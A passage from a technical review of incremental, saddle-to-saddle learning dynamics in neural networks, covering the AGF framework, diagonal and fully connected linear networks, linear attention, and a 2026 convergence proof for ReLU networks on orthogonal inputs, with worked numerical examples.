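The first coefficient, β₁, activates first. It is positive, which is the wrong sign, because x₁ is correlated with x₂, which has a large positive coefficient in the target. When the second coefficient activates at time 6.7, β₁ can't go directly to its negative target value while s₁ is still 1, so it returns to zero. The integral s₁ then falls from 1 to −1 at a rate of 0.12, which takes 16.7 units of time, and only then does β₁ become negative. In AGF, the first neuron activates, goes dormant, loses all its accumulated utility by time 15 and activates again at time 23.3. Kunin and colleagues plot the same kind of example, and in their simulations the accumulated utility touches zero when the neuron's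 direction flips.

The algorithm resembles a standard method for computing Lasso solutions. The Lasso is a regression that minimizes the loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Its optimality condition has the same form as the condition on sᵢ, with λ = 1/t, except that t times the current Gᵢ replaces the integral of Gᵢ over the whole path. The Lasso solution changes continuously with λ, while the flow jumps.

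As in AGF generally, the next coefficient to activate is not always the one with the largest |Gᵢ|. Pesme and Flammarion use this to show that gradient flow does not always leave a saddle along the direction of most negative curvature, contrary to a common belief. Always following that direction would reproduce orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that can end at a different solution. Gradient flow ends at the solution whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values among those that minimize the loss.

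After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that Burger, Möller, Benning and Osher had already published the algorithm in 2013 as a method for recovering sparse signals, with no connection to neural networks.

### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Kunin and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that the saddles and jump times produced by AGF converge to those of Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm as α → 0. The proof matches the two procedures step by step. The neuron with the smallest jump time is the coordinate whose sᵢ first reaches 1 or −1. AGF's cost minimization step solves the same sign-constrained problem as Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm, because an active neuron must become dormant before its coefficient can change sign.

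The theorem compares two algorithms, and the link to gradient flow comes from Pesme and Flammarion, who proved that gradient flow in accelerated time converges to the output of their algorithm, uniformly on any closed time interval that contains no jump times. Uniform convergence across a jump time is impossible because the limit is discontinuous there. To control the jumps, they measured progress by distance travelled, which stretches each jump into a path of finite length. This also gave them the flow's path from one saddle to the next.

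Their assumptions are mild. The inputs must be in general position, which rules out certain exact coincidences between columns of the data and holds with probability 1 for data from a continuous distribution. The number of samples may be larger or smaller than the number of coefficients. The limit stays the same if each uᵢ starts at its own constant multiple of α. It changes if uᵢ starts at α^kᵢ, and the algorithm then needs a weight for each coordinate. AGF gives the same correction, since a neuron that starts at α² must accumulate twice as much utility as one that starts at α.

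Kunin and colleagues plotted the loss of a diagonal network for several values of α, and the curves approached the AGF staircase as α decreased. But the proof doesn't give a rate of convergence, and in Pesme and Flammarion's experiments the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle. For a given small α, predictions of the later jumps are therefore less certain than the prediction of the first.

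In general the sequence can be long, and coefficients can activate and deactivate together. The only general bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Pesme and Flammarion also show that the sequence is simple if the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the target has r nonzero coefficients of clearly different sizes. The flow then learns these coefficients one at a time, from largest to smallest, and none deactivates. Coefficient i activates at a time of about 1/|βᵢ|.

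Pesme and Flammarion credit Berthier's *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2022) with the first proof that gradient flow converges to a piecewise constant process. His result connected the saddles to the Lasso solutions when there are enough data to determine the coefficients. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023), Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear models with diagonal weights. Under stronger assumptions about the trajectory, they proved that at most one new weight becomes nonzero at each stage.

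None of these results proves AGF for networks in which a neuron can turn in many directions. Diagonal networks have three properties that fully connected networks lack: each neuron moves on a circle, each coefficient has an explicit formula, and the cost minimization step has only one solution.

### Fully connected linear networks

A fully connected two-layer linear network computes f(x) = AWx, where the rows of W are the input weights of the H neurons and the columns of A are their output weights. Individual neurons are a poor unit of analysis here, because one can mix them with any invertible matrix M, replacing A and W with AM⁻¹ and MW, without changing the function. Gradient flow also ties the neurons' movements together, because it conserves a quantity for every pair of neurons as well as for each one. In practice, many neurons grow together to learn the first singular mode, and no particular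 neuron moves from dormant to active.

Kunin and colleagues therefore replace neurons with orthogonal basis vectors. They write the map AW as a sum of rank-one maps, one for each singular value, and call a basis vector active when its singular value is of order one. Each round of AGF moves one basis vector from the dormant set to the active set, and the rank of the map grows by one.

The next step is to find the utility of a basis vector. Let Σxx be the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σyx the correlation matrix E[y xᵀ]. If the active vectors compute the linear map β, the correlation between the residual and the inputs is

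R = Σyx − βΣxx.

A dormant vector with output part a and input part w has utility aᵀRw. Kunin and colleagues maximize the sum of these utilities while keeping the vectors orthogonal. The dormant vectors then align with the singular modes of R, and a vector aligned with a mode of strength σ has utility σ/2, as in a network with whitened inputs. The vector aligned with the strongest mode activates first.

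In the cost minimization step, k active vectors together find the linear map of rank k that best fits the target. This is reduced-rank regression, which has had a known solution since the 1970s. One first takes the ordinary least-squares map ΣyxΣxx⁻¹ and then projects its output onto k directions, the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

Q = ΣyxΣxx⁻¹Σyxᵀ.

The eigenvalue μᵢ of Q is how much of the target's variance along the i-th of these output directions a linear map can explain. Projecting onto the first k directions leaves R equal to the part of Σyx orthogonal to them, and the next round starts from this matrix.

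This procedure is the same as Greedy Low-Rank Learning, an algorithm that Zhiyuan Li, Yuping Luo and Kaifeng Lyu published in 2020 for matrix factorization. It repeatedly adds a tiny component along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient and then runs gradient descent to convergence. It outputs a list of matrices of increasing rank but not the times at which they appear, which AGF also predicts.

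### Conjecture 4.1

Conjecture 4.1 of Kunin and colleagues puts these steps together for α → 0, when the target is an exact linear map of Gaussian inputs. After k jumps, the network computes the best map of rank k, and the loss is

½(μₖ₊₁ + μₖ₊₂ + …).

A dormant vector activates when its accumulated utility reaches 1, which determines the activation times. In each round, the j-th ranked dormant vector accumulates utility at a rate equal to the j-th singular value of R in that round. For example, the vector that activates second ranks second in the first round and first in the next.

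As an example, suppose two inputs have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and the two targets are 2x₁ and x₂. The singular values of Σyx are 4.67 and 0.43, and the eigenvalues of Q are 8.53 and 0.47. The first jump comes at 1/4.67 = 0.21, and the loss falls from 4.5 to 0.23. By then the second vector has accumulated 0.43 × 0.21 = 0.09. Fitting the first direction changes the remaining singular value from 0.43 to 0.46, so the second vector needs a further 0.91/0.46 = 1.99 units of time. It jumps at 2.20, earlier than the 1/0.43 = 2.34 predicted from its initial singular value.

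The jump times are simpler when Σxx commutes with ΣyxᵀΣyx, so the same input directions diagonalize both matrices. The singular modes of R then stay the same from round to round, and mode k jumps at time 1/σₖ, where σₖ is its singular value in Σyx. Kunin and colleagues note that these times and the corresponding loss levels match those that Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien derived for gradient flow with vanishing initial weights in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019).

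When the matrices do not commute, the modes of R rotate after every jump. A dormant vector that had lined up with the second mode of the old R may be a mixture of several modes of the new one, so it is unclear which vector will reach the threshold first. Conjecture 4.1 assumes that the dormant vectors keep their ranking throughout. A standard theorem on projections shows that the old and new singular values interlace, but not how far the singular vectors turn. Kunin and colleagues therefore regard the conjecture as open.

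They tested it by training networks on Gaussian inputs whose covariance had power-law eigenvalues, with targets from a random linear map. The matrices commuted in one run but not in the other. In both runs, the predicted sizes and times closely followed the singular values of AW.

There is also a gap in the commuting case that isn't visible in the formula for the loss levels. The first vector to activate lies along the mode with the largest σ, but the best rank-one map uses the direction with the largest μ. Take the earlier example of two uncorrelated inputs with variances 4 and 1 and coefficients 0.5 and 1.5, and give each input its own output. The modes have σ = 2 and 1.5 but μ = 1 and 2.25. Gradient flow learns the first mode at time 0.5, and the loss falls from 1.625 to 1.125. Conjecture 4.1, read with the eigenvalues in decreasing order, puts this plateau at 0.5 because it assumes that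 the network has learned the other mode.

A small correlation between the inputs would probably remove the discrepancy, because the first active vector would then start slightly off its mode. The rank-one loss has no local minimum other than the global one, so gradient flow would move the vector to the other mode in a time that doesn't grow as α → 0. The conjecture may therefore hold for typical data but fail for some of the data on which it seems easiest to check. The two rankings always agree for whitened inputs, where μ = σ².

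*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) supports the predicted times for whitened inputs. The output weights start at zero, and the input weights start as a random set of orthogonal columns of length √(2ρ). The singular directions of the network first align with those of the target, in ordinary time of order one, while the loss stays at its initial value. By time s ln(1/ρ), the network has learned every singular value above 1/(2s), provided it has enough neurons. Since ρ corresponds to α², this time is 2s in accelerated time, which agrees with the AGF rule that a mode of strength σ appears at 1/σ.

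Martin and colleagues also show that when the input, hidden and output dimensions grow together and the target has a number of modes proportional to them, the separate steps merge into a continuous process that learns the spectrum from the top down. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even when the network learns one mode after another. In simulations with 500 input dimensions, the loss curves approached the predicted limit as ρ decreased.

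For deep linear networks, the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes starting weights from which the modes evolve independently from the start and sequential learning fails. Any proof of Conjecture 4.1 would thus have to use the randomness of the initial weights. According to the survey, it is not yet clear whether sequential learning always occurs when all the modes are coupled.

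### Linear attention and regression in context

The third model is a simplified transformer that learns to do regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence contains N pairs (xₙ, yₙ) with yₙ = b·xₙ, followed by a new input x′. The coefficient vector b is drawn at random for each sequence, so the network has to infer it from the pairs. The loss is the squared error on the missing value y′ = b·x′.

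The network has H attention heads and no softmax, the nonlinear step that normalizes attention weights in an ordinary transformer. Yedi Zhang, Aaditya Singh, Peter Latham and Andrew Saxe (2025) had shown that for suitable starting weights the prediction reduces to

ŷ = Σₕ Vₕ Σₙ yₙ (xₙ·Kₕ)(Qₕ·x′),

where Vₕ is a number and Kₕ and Qₕ are vectors. Each head compares the examples along the direction Kₕ and the new input along the direction Qₕ. A head's output is a product of three weights, so it behaves like a neuron with κ = 3, even though the activations are linear. This requires each head to have rank one, as otherwise it would combine several such products.

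Let λ₁ > λ₂ > … be the variances of the inputs along their principal components, with directions v₁, v₂ and so on. The utility of a dormant head at the start is

N V Qᵀ Σxx² K.

The covariance matrix appears twice, once from the examples and once from the new input. The utility is largest when K and Q both point along the first principal component, up to sign, and the three weights share the norm equally, each with size 1/√3. The maximal utility is then Nλ₁²/(3√3). Once the network has learned the first k − 1 components, the same calculation gives Nλₖ²/(3√3) for the next one. Kunin and colleagues prove that the utility has no other local maxima.

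In the cost minimization step, the losses of heads on different components separate, so each new head can be fitted alone. The best coefficient for component k is

Aₖ = 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + (N + 1)λₖ),

where the sum before the last term runs over all the variances. Learning this component lowers the loss by ½Nλₖ²Aₖ. With two components of variance 2 and 1 and N = 10 examples, A₁ = 0.04 and A₂ = 0.071, and the loss falls from 1.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.34.

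The loss doesn't reach zero, although ten noise-free examples determine b exactly in two dimensions. An exact solution would divide by the variance of the inputs in each particular sequence, while the network multiplies by a fixed number that is right only on average. As N grows, the variance within a sequence approaches the true variance, so the remaining loss tends to zero.

The order and sizes of the drops thus follow from the input variances. The times do not, because starting directions still matter when κ = 3, so Kunin and colleagues use the lower bound for a head that points in the best direction from the start. A head of norm ρ then has 1/ρ decreasing at the rate Nλₖ²/√3 in ordinary time. If μ is the largest norm among the dormant heads just after some earlier jump, the jump for component k comes at least

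√3/(N λₖ² μ)

units of ordinary time after that jump. In the example above, from the same starting norm, the bound for the second component is four times as long as for the first.

The order in which components are learned is also less certain than the utility formula suggests. As with quadratic neurons, a favourable initialization can let a head learn the second component first. In the example, the first plateau would then be at 1.14 instead of 0.7.

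Kunin and colleagues checked the predictions by training such a network and tracking the singular values of the matrix ΣₕVₕKₕQₕᵀ, which measure how much of each component the heads have learned. The singular values rose one at a time and levelled off at the predicted coefficients Aₖ. A numerical run of AGF closely matched both the levels and the times of these rises, but the analytical bounds gave only the earliest possible times. The components and loss levels also agree with the earlier analysis by Zhang, Singh and colleagues. No theorem shows that gradient flow converges to AGF in this model, so the evidence for the times comes from simulation.

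## ReLU networks: from early alignment to a convergence proof

The proof for diagonal linear networks doesn't carry over to ReLU neurons, which can point in any direction in input space. Researchers have understood how such neurons behave near the origin since about 2018. A proof that follows a ReLU network through a long series of saddles appeared only in May 2026, and it requires the training inputs to be perpendicular to one another.

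### Early alignment

Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points, x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, with labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Large initial weights produced an irregular curve. When they multiplied the same initial weights by 0.1 or less, the network joined neighbouring points with straight lines. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the learned function at the input where it switches on. In the runs from small weights, the kinks gathered at a few positions while the loss hardly changed, and then the loss fell.

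In their explanation, the training points divide the space of weight vectors into sectors, and all weight vectors in a sector are active on the same points. Near the origin the network's output is almost zero, so the residual at each point is approximately its label. The force on a neuron is then proportional to a vector D that depends only on the neuron's sector. D is the sum of label times input over the points on which the neuron is active. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards D, and one with a negative output weight turns away from it. If the neuron crosses into another sector, D changes.

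Let G(w) = w·D, where D is the vector for the sector that contains w. G is continuous across sector borders, because a data point x that switches on or off at a border has w·x = 0 there and contributes nothing. Each neuron's direction moves to increase or decrease G, depending on the sign of its output weight, so the neurons gather at the local maxima and minima of G on the unit sphere. The number and positions of these extrema depend on the data, not on the number of neurons. Up to a constant factor, G is the utility of a dormant neuron with a fixed output weight, so early alignment is AGF's utility maximization step.

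Once a neuron has aligned, the logarithm of its norm grows at a rate proportional to ‖D‖, so neurons start to affect the output in order of decreasing ‖D‖. From this, Maennel and colleagues concluded that gradient flow from vanishing weights can end at only finitely many functions for given data, however wide the network is. Adding one neuron at a time and training to convergence after each addition, much as AGF does, can also produce each of these functions, though they did not calculate when the additions happen. They tested such a greedy procedure on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It reached about the same test accuracy as ordinary training with many training images, but did clearly worse with few.

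They also found that the initial weights can be too small. Suppose all inputs lie inside the unit ball, each has an extra coordinate equal to 1 that serves as a bias, and all labels are positive. G then has a single extremum. In the limit of vanishing initial weights, every neuron that stays active aligns with this extremum, and the network computes the function of one neuron, which usually can't fit the labels. With small but finite initial weights, some neurons are still in other sectors when the loss first drops, and they can activate later.

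In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) regard this analysis near the origin as informal and prove a version of it for classification. They assume nothing about the structure of the data, but they replace the ReLU with a very slightly smoothed version and need the input dimension to be odd. At the end of the alignment phase, some neurons point along a global extremum of G, and the norms of all the others are smaller by a power of the initialization scale. The number of neurons needed to find a given extremum with probability 1 − δ grows only like ln(1/δ). As the weights then grow to ordinary size, the network stays close to a small network with one neuron per extremum. This settles the first escape from the origin for their model and loss. For the rest of training, they treat only data with an XOR-like pattern and have to assume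 that a network of four neurons converges, which they check numerically.

Other proofs cover complete training runs, but on data so regular that learning does not happen in steps. *Gradient Descent on Two-Layer Nets* (Lyu, Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analysed classification of symmetric, linearly separable data. The symmetry makes the network fit all labels at the same time, without an intermediate saddle. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) studied positively correlated inputs with labels from one neuron, where the active neurons all align and behave like a single neuron.

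### Two jumps on orthogonal inputs

*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) contains the first proof of a training run with an intermediate saddle. The proof assumes that the n training inputs are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The loss is 1/(2n) times the sum of the squared errors. Each neuron starts balanced, meaning that the absolute value of its output weight equals the norm of its input weights. The conserved quantity q is then zero, so the neuron stays balanced throughout training and its output weight can't change sign.

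With orthonormal inputs, the component of a neuron's weights along x_i changes at the speed

d(w·x_i)/dt = (1/n) r_i a if w·x_i > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where r_i is the residual at point i. Each component therefore responds to its own training point and to no other. If a component starts negative, it never changes. If it starts positive and the label has the same sign as the output weight a, it grows. If the signs differ, it shrinks to zero and the neuron switches off on that point for good. So a neuron ends up working on the points where it was active at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its output weight. Those are the points it covers.

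Boursier and colleagues then made one strong assumption: some neuron covers every point with a positive label, and some other neuron covers every point with a negative label. Let D₊ be the sum of y_i x_i over the positive points, divided by n, and let D₋ be the same for the negative points. Neurons that cover all positive points align with D₊, and the sum u of their squared norms obeys

du/dt ≈ 2‖D₊‖ u (1 − u/(n‖D₊‖)).

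This is the logistic equation of a linear network's mode, with ‖D₊‖ in place of the singular value. In accelerated time, these neurons jump at 1/‖D₊‖ and fit all the positive labels at once. Neurons that cover only some of the positive points grow more slowly, and after the jump they have nothing left to fit. The network fits the negative labels in the same way at time 1/‖D₋‖. If ‖D₊‖ > ‖D₋‖, then between the two jumps the flow stays near a saddle where the network fits the positive labels and outputs almost zero on the other points.

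The loss reaches zero, and the final network is equivalent to one with two neurons. As α → 0, it also has the smallest weight norm of all networks that fit the data exactly. Boursier and colleagues illustrated this by training 60 neurons on two perpendicular points, (−0.5, 1) with label −1 and (2, 1) with label 1. The network left the first saddle after about 5,000 iterations and the second after about 11,000. This is close to the theoretical prediction that it leaves the second saddle at twice the time of the first, since the ratio of ‖D₊‖ to ‖D₋‖ is 2.

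The assumption about covering neurons requires a network whose width grows exponentially with the number of data points. A neuron with a random direction is active on each orthogonal input with probability ½, independently of the others, so it covers all n₊ positive points with probability 2^−(n₊+1). The extra factor of ½ comes from the sign of the output weight. With 10 points of each sign, one neuron in 2,048 covers the points of a given sign. With 50 of each, it is one in about 2 × 10¹⁵. Boursier and colleagues expected that a narrower network would still reach zero loss, but would visit more saddles and end with a larger norm than necessary.

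### The algorithm of Town and colleagues

Town and colleagues proved this for networks of realistic width. They also take orthonormal inputs and balanced initial weights, with random directions, random signs and size α in both layers. They require w·x_i to stay at zero once it reaches zero, which corresponds to setting the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, as PyTorch does. Boursier and colleagues had shown that with orthogonal inputs, no other fixed slope at zero gives a gradient flow that exists for all time.

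They require at least one neuron to cover each point, instead of requiring one neuron to cover all of them. Each neuron must cover at least one point, and no two neurons may cover exactly the same points. No label may be zero, and no two neurons may reach the threshold at exactly the same time, which fails only for exceptional labels.

Since the norms of dormant neurons are tiny powers of α, they work with a norm exponent ℓ, defined by

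‖w‖ = α^(−ℓ).

It starts at −1, where the norm is α, and the neuron activates when ℓ reaches 0. At any saddle, a dormant neuron has its own vector D, equal to 1/n times the sum of y_i x_i over the points it covers that the network has not yet fitted. Because the inputs are orthonormal, its length is

‖D‖ = (1/n) √(sum of y_i² over those points).

The neuron turns almost immediately towards D, or towards −D if its output weight is negative. Then d(ln‖w‖)/dt = ‖D‖, so in accelerated time the exponent rises at the constant rate ‖D‖ until the next jump. In AGF's terms, the largest normalized utility is ‖D‖/2 and the accumulated utility is 1 + ℓ.

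The algorithm needs only the labels and the sets of covered points:

1. Set every ℓ to −1 and mark every point as unfitted.
2. Compute ‖D‖ for every dormant neuron.
3. Each dormant neuron needs −ℓ/‖D‖ more units of accelerated time to activate. The neuron with the shortest remaining time activates.
4. Raise the exponents of the other dormant neurons by their own rates multiplied by the time that has passed.
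5. The new active neuron fits exactly the unfitted points that it covers, and the other active neurons don't move. Mark these points as fitted and return to step 2.

The loop ends when no dormant neuron covers an unfitted point. Each jump lowers the loss by n‖D‖²/2, where ‖D‖ is the activating neuron's value just before the jump. All neurons start equally far from activating, so the first to activate is also the one that lowers the loss most. This need not hold at later jumps.

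### Four points and three neurons

Suppose four orthonormal inputs have labels 4, 3, 2 and 2.5, and three neurons have positive output weights. Neuron A covers points 1 and 2, neuron B covers points 1 and 3, and neuron C covers only point 4. The loss starts at (16 + 9 + 4 + 6.25)/8 ≈ 4.41.

In the first round, the growth rates are √25/4 = 1.25 for A, √20/4 = 1.118 for B and 2.5/4 = 0.625 for C. Neuron A activates at time 1/1.25 = 0.8 and fits points 1 and 2, which lowers the loss by 25/8 = 3.125. At time 0.8, the exponent is −1 + 0.8 × 1.118 = −0.106 for B and −0.5 for C.

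In the second round, point 1 no longer contributes to B's growth, so B's rate falls to 2/4 = 0.5, while C still grows at 0.625. B still activates next because it needs only 0.106/0.5 = 0.21 more units of time, while C needs 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. B jumps at time 1.01 and lowers the loss by 4/8 = 0.5. C follows at 1.6 and lowers it by 6.25/8 = 0.78.

| Accelerated time | Exponent of A | Exponent of B | Exponent of C | Loss after the jump |
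|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4.41 |
| 0.8 | 0, activates | −0.106 | −0.5 | 1.28 |
| 1.01 | active | 0, activates | −0.368 | 0.78 |
| 1.6 | active | active | 0, activates | 0 |

After the first jump, C has a higher growth rate than B and would reduce the loss more. If both had restarted from norm α at time 0.8, C would have activated next, since it would have needed 1.6 units of time and B would have needed 2. B activates before C because it keeps the norm it built up while point 1 was still unfitted. Most of that growth came from a label that B never ends up fitting. This is AGF's carry-over of accumulated utility, and it matters when comparing the activation order with one based only on a solution's loss and complexity.

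The coverage sets matter as much as the labels. If a fourth neuron covered all four points, its rate would be √35.25/4 = 1.48, and it would fit all four in a single jump at time 0.67. If it covered only point 2, it would grow at rate 0.75 until time 0.8, when its exponent would be −0.4. It would then stop growing permanently, because A would have fitted the only point it covered.

The example also shows how small α has to be before the steps become visible. As with a linear mode, how long a drop lasts doesn't depend on α. Each drop lasts about 2.2/‖D‖ units of ordinary time, or 1.8 for A and 4.4 for B. At α = 0.0001, the gap between their jumps is 0.21 × ln(10,000) = 1.9 units, so the two drops would merge. At α = e^−500, the gap is about 106 units, so a long plateau separates them.

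### How the convergence proof works

Town and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, as α → 0, the weights in accelerated time converge to the piecewise constant process that the algorithm describes. The convergence is uniform away from time zero and the jump times, as in Pesme and Flammarion's theorem for diagonal networks.

The proof first shows that, after a vanishing amount of accelerated time, neurons with positive output weights switch off on the negatively labelled points and neurons with negative output weights switch off on the positively labelled points. From then on, the two groups train as independent networks, so it is enough to treat the case where all labels are positive.

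Town and colleagues then argue by induction over the saddles. They assume that at some moment between two jumps the network is in the state the algorithm gives: the dormant neurons have the predicted exponents, the active neurons have their final norms, the errors on fitted points are smaller than some power of α, and every neuron points almost exactly along its D. They follow the network through three phases to show that these conditions hold again after the next jump.

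- **Slow growth.** This phase lasts until the next neuron reaches norm α^ε, where ε is a small number that the proof can choose freely. All dormant neurons keep their directions and grow at constant rates. Their combined output is negligible, so the active neurons hardly move.
- **Rapid fitting.** The neuron grows from α^ε to its final norm and fits its points. This takes an amount of accelerated time that shrinks with ε, and so it becomes an instantaneous jump in the limit.
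- **Realignment.** The remaining dormant neurons turn towards their new vectors D, which no longer include the points that the network has just fitted. They then grow slowly again.

The rapid fitting phase is the hardest to analyse, because the growing neuron may still be active on points that other neurons have already fitted. In the four-point example, B stays active on point 1 after A has fitted it. The component of B's weights along x₁ stops growing at time 0.8, when its size is about α^0.106, but the component along x₃ keeps growing, so B turns towards x₃. When B becomes large, its unwanted output on point 1 is of order α^0.106. This vanishes as α → 0, but the proof has to bound it and show that neither A nor B moves far in response. This problem does not arise in the 2022 two-jump case, because the two neurons that matter there share no points.

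### Six neurons on 64 points

Town and colleagues checked the predictions on 64 orthonormal points in 64 dimensions with a network of six neurons. They drew the labels as absolute values of standard normal numbers, so all labels were positive and only one of the two independent processes occurred. The initial norm was e^−500, or about 10^−217. The product of two such weights is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they stored rescaled weights and kept the logarithm of the scale separately.

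The loss showed long plateaus and sudden drops, and the drops came at the times the algorithm had predicted without any training. The first came after about 507,000 steps of size 0.01, which is plausible. Growing exponentially from e^−500 to order one in that time requires ‖D‖ ≈ 0.099, which means the squared labels of the neuron's points add up to about 40. The expected total over all 64 points is 64, so the first neuron to activate covered somewhat more than half of it.

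On a logarithmic scale, the norms of the six neurons followed straight lines whose slopes fell whenever another neuron fitted some of their points. The slopes can only fall, because the set of unfitted points only shrinks. As predicted, the dormant neurons also pointed along their old vectors D just before the first jump and had turned to the new ones within a few thousand steps after it.

This is one run on data that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it tests whether the limit describes training at a finite α but provides little evidence about other data. The network was also smaller than the theorem normally needs. Six neurons with random directions all miss a given point with probability 1/64, so they cover all 64 points in only about 37% of random draws. Since the loss in this run fell below 10^−20, its six neurons must have covered every point.

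### The norm of the final network

A narrow network reaches zero loss with several neurons per sign, and Town and colleagues asked how much larger its weights are than necessary. After all jumps, half the squared norm of the weights is the sum of n‖D‖ over the active neurons. In the four-point example this is 5 + 2 + 2.5 = 9.5. A single neuron covering all four points would achieve the smallest possible value, √35.25 ≈ 5.9.

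Theorem 3 bounds this quantity for random initial weights. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels, then with high probability

½‖θ‖² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋) · max|y_i|.

For labels of similar size, the minimum also grows like √n, so the network's final value is within a constant factor of it. A network that used a separate neuron for each point would have a value proportional to n.

The square root comes from how random neurons divide the points. Each newly active neuron covers about half of the remaining points whose labels match its sign. If all positive labels equal 1, the neurons contribute about √(n₊/2), √(n₊/4), √(n₊/8) and so on, for a total of about 2.4√n₊, whereas the minimum is √n₊. After about log n jumps, almost nothing is left to fit.

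The theorem requires ln m to be much smaller than n̄^(1/8)/ln n̄, where m is the width and n̄ is the smaller of n₊ and n₋, so it applies only when n is extremely large. For a million points of each sign, the right-hand side is about 0.4, but the network needs about 50 neurons to cover the points, which already makes ln m about 3.9. At realistic sizes, simulations are better evidence. Town and colleagues trained networks whose width grew like ln n, and the squared norm of the trained networks grew like √n, at the same rate as the minimum. In another test with 32 points, widening the network brought the squared norm closer to the minimum when training started from tiny weights, but with PyTorch's default initial weights, the norm kept growing with the width. Theorem 3 does not capture the benefit of extra width because its proof ignores which neurons the algorithm selects.

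### How wide the network must be

A network can fit a point only if some neuron covers it, and a random neuron covers a given point with probability ¼. The probability that at least one of the n points is covered by none of the m neurons is at most n(3/4)^m, so a width of order log n is enough to cover every point with high probability. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, had already proved that such a network fits the data exactly. For 1,000 points and a failure probability of 1%, their theorem requires 47 neurons. It holds for any initialization scale, provided that each neuron's output weight is at least as large as the norm of its input weights, and it allows slightly correlated inputs. It does not describe the norm of the solution or, for ordinary random weights, the order in which the network fits the points.

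Reaching the minimum norm, however, requires a width exponential in n. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, studied the same orthogonal data with a small penalty on the squared weights. They proved that, for both large and small initial weights, gradient flow misses the global minimum of the penalized loss with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−n*), where n* is the larger of n₊ and n₋. Since the penalized solutions approach the minimum-norm solutions as the penalty goes to zero, they concluded that narrower networks fit the data without reaching the minimum norm. For small α, the algorithm of Town and colleagues shows why. If two neurons share the positive labels, their contributions to ½‖θ‖² are the lengths of two perpendicular vectors, which add up to more than the length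 of the vectors' sum, the contribution of a single neuron fitting the same labels.

Below a width of order log n, the network usually leaves some points unfitted. Between that and exponential width, it fits all points through several jumps, and its norm is above the minimum but of the same order. With exponentially many neurons, it fits them all in two jumps with minimal norm.

The upper limit on m in Theorem 2 is not entirely clear. In their informal summary, Town and colleagues ask for m to be far below 2^(n/2), but their own probability estimate gives a stricter limit when the labels are evenly split between positive and negative. In that case, two neurons are likely to cover exactly the same points once m approaches 2^(n/4). With 64 points, that is about 65,000 neurons instead of 4 billion. The difference probably affects the proof more than the behaviour, since they expect that neurons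 covering the same points can be merged into one.

### How new the result is

Town and colleagues describe their work as the first rigorous proof of incremental learning in ReLU networks, but some earlier results come close. The 2022 proof by Boursier and colleagues already follows a ReLU network from one saddle to another, though in at most two jumps. Town and colleagues recover this result as a special case of their algorithm.

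Dana and colleagues also proved that the loss can fall in several steps. They divided n orthonormal points into p equal groups and initialized each of p neurons to be active only on its own group. They kept the size of the initial weights fixed and let n grow. In suitably rescaled time, the loss then converges to a step function with at most p steps, and each group's step occurs at the inverse of the root mean square of its labels. The mechanism is the same as for α → 0. To fit its group, a neuron's norm must grow from order one to order (np)^(1/4), and the logarithm of the latter, ln(np)/4, plays the role of ln(1/α). But because the groups don't overlap, no neuron slows down when another activates, and each step time depends only on that group's labels.

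In 2023, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz studied incremental learning in two-layer networks with a nonlinear activation other than ReLU. Town and colleagues consider their activation function and training algorithm far from standard practice.

The 2026 proof adds sequences of saddles of any length, starting from ordinary random directions, in which neurons compete for the same data points and carry their growth from one saddle to the next. Its claim to be first is fair in this sense. It is also the first general confirmation of AGF's picture for ReLU neurons in which accumulated utility has to carry over between rounds, though only for orthogonal data.

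### What orthogonal inputs leave out

At most d inputs can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so the theorem covers only data sets with n ≤ d. Random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, but not close enough to orthogonal for these proofs. The 2022 analysis by Boursier and colleagues allows inner products of order α, while two random unit vectors in 10,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.01. The convergence theorem of Dana and colleagues covers such data if d is at least of order n², and their simulations suggest that a much smaller d is enough. In 100 dimensions, networks with a number of neurons proportional to log n almost always fitted up to about 2,900 random points and almost never fitted more than 3,100. However, no one has proved in which order the network fits the points for such data.

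Orthogonality also makes AGF much simpler, because an active neuron never readjusts or becomes dormant again and the cost minimization step has a one-line solution. When Boursier and colleagues repeated their experiment on inputs that were not orthogonal, neurons kept turning while they grew, so alignment and growth were no longer separate.

The meaning of "feature" changes too. In a linear network, the features are singular modes, which depend only on the data. Here, a feature is a group of training points that lie on the active side of a neuron at initialization, so a different random seed gives different groups, jump times and loss levels. The labels can be any nonzero numbers, so the proof describes how a network memorizes values and doesn't show how it would learn a pattern that many inputs share.

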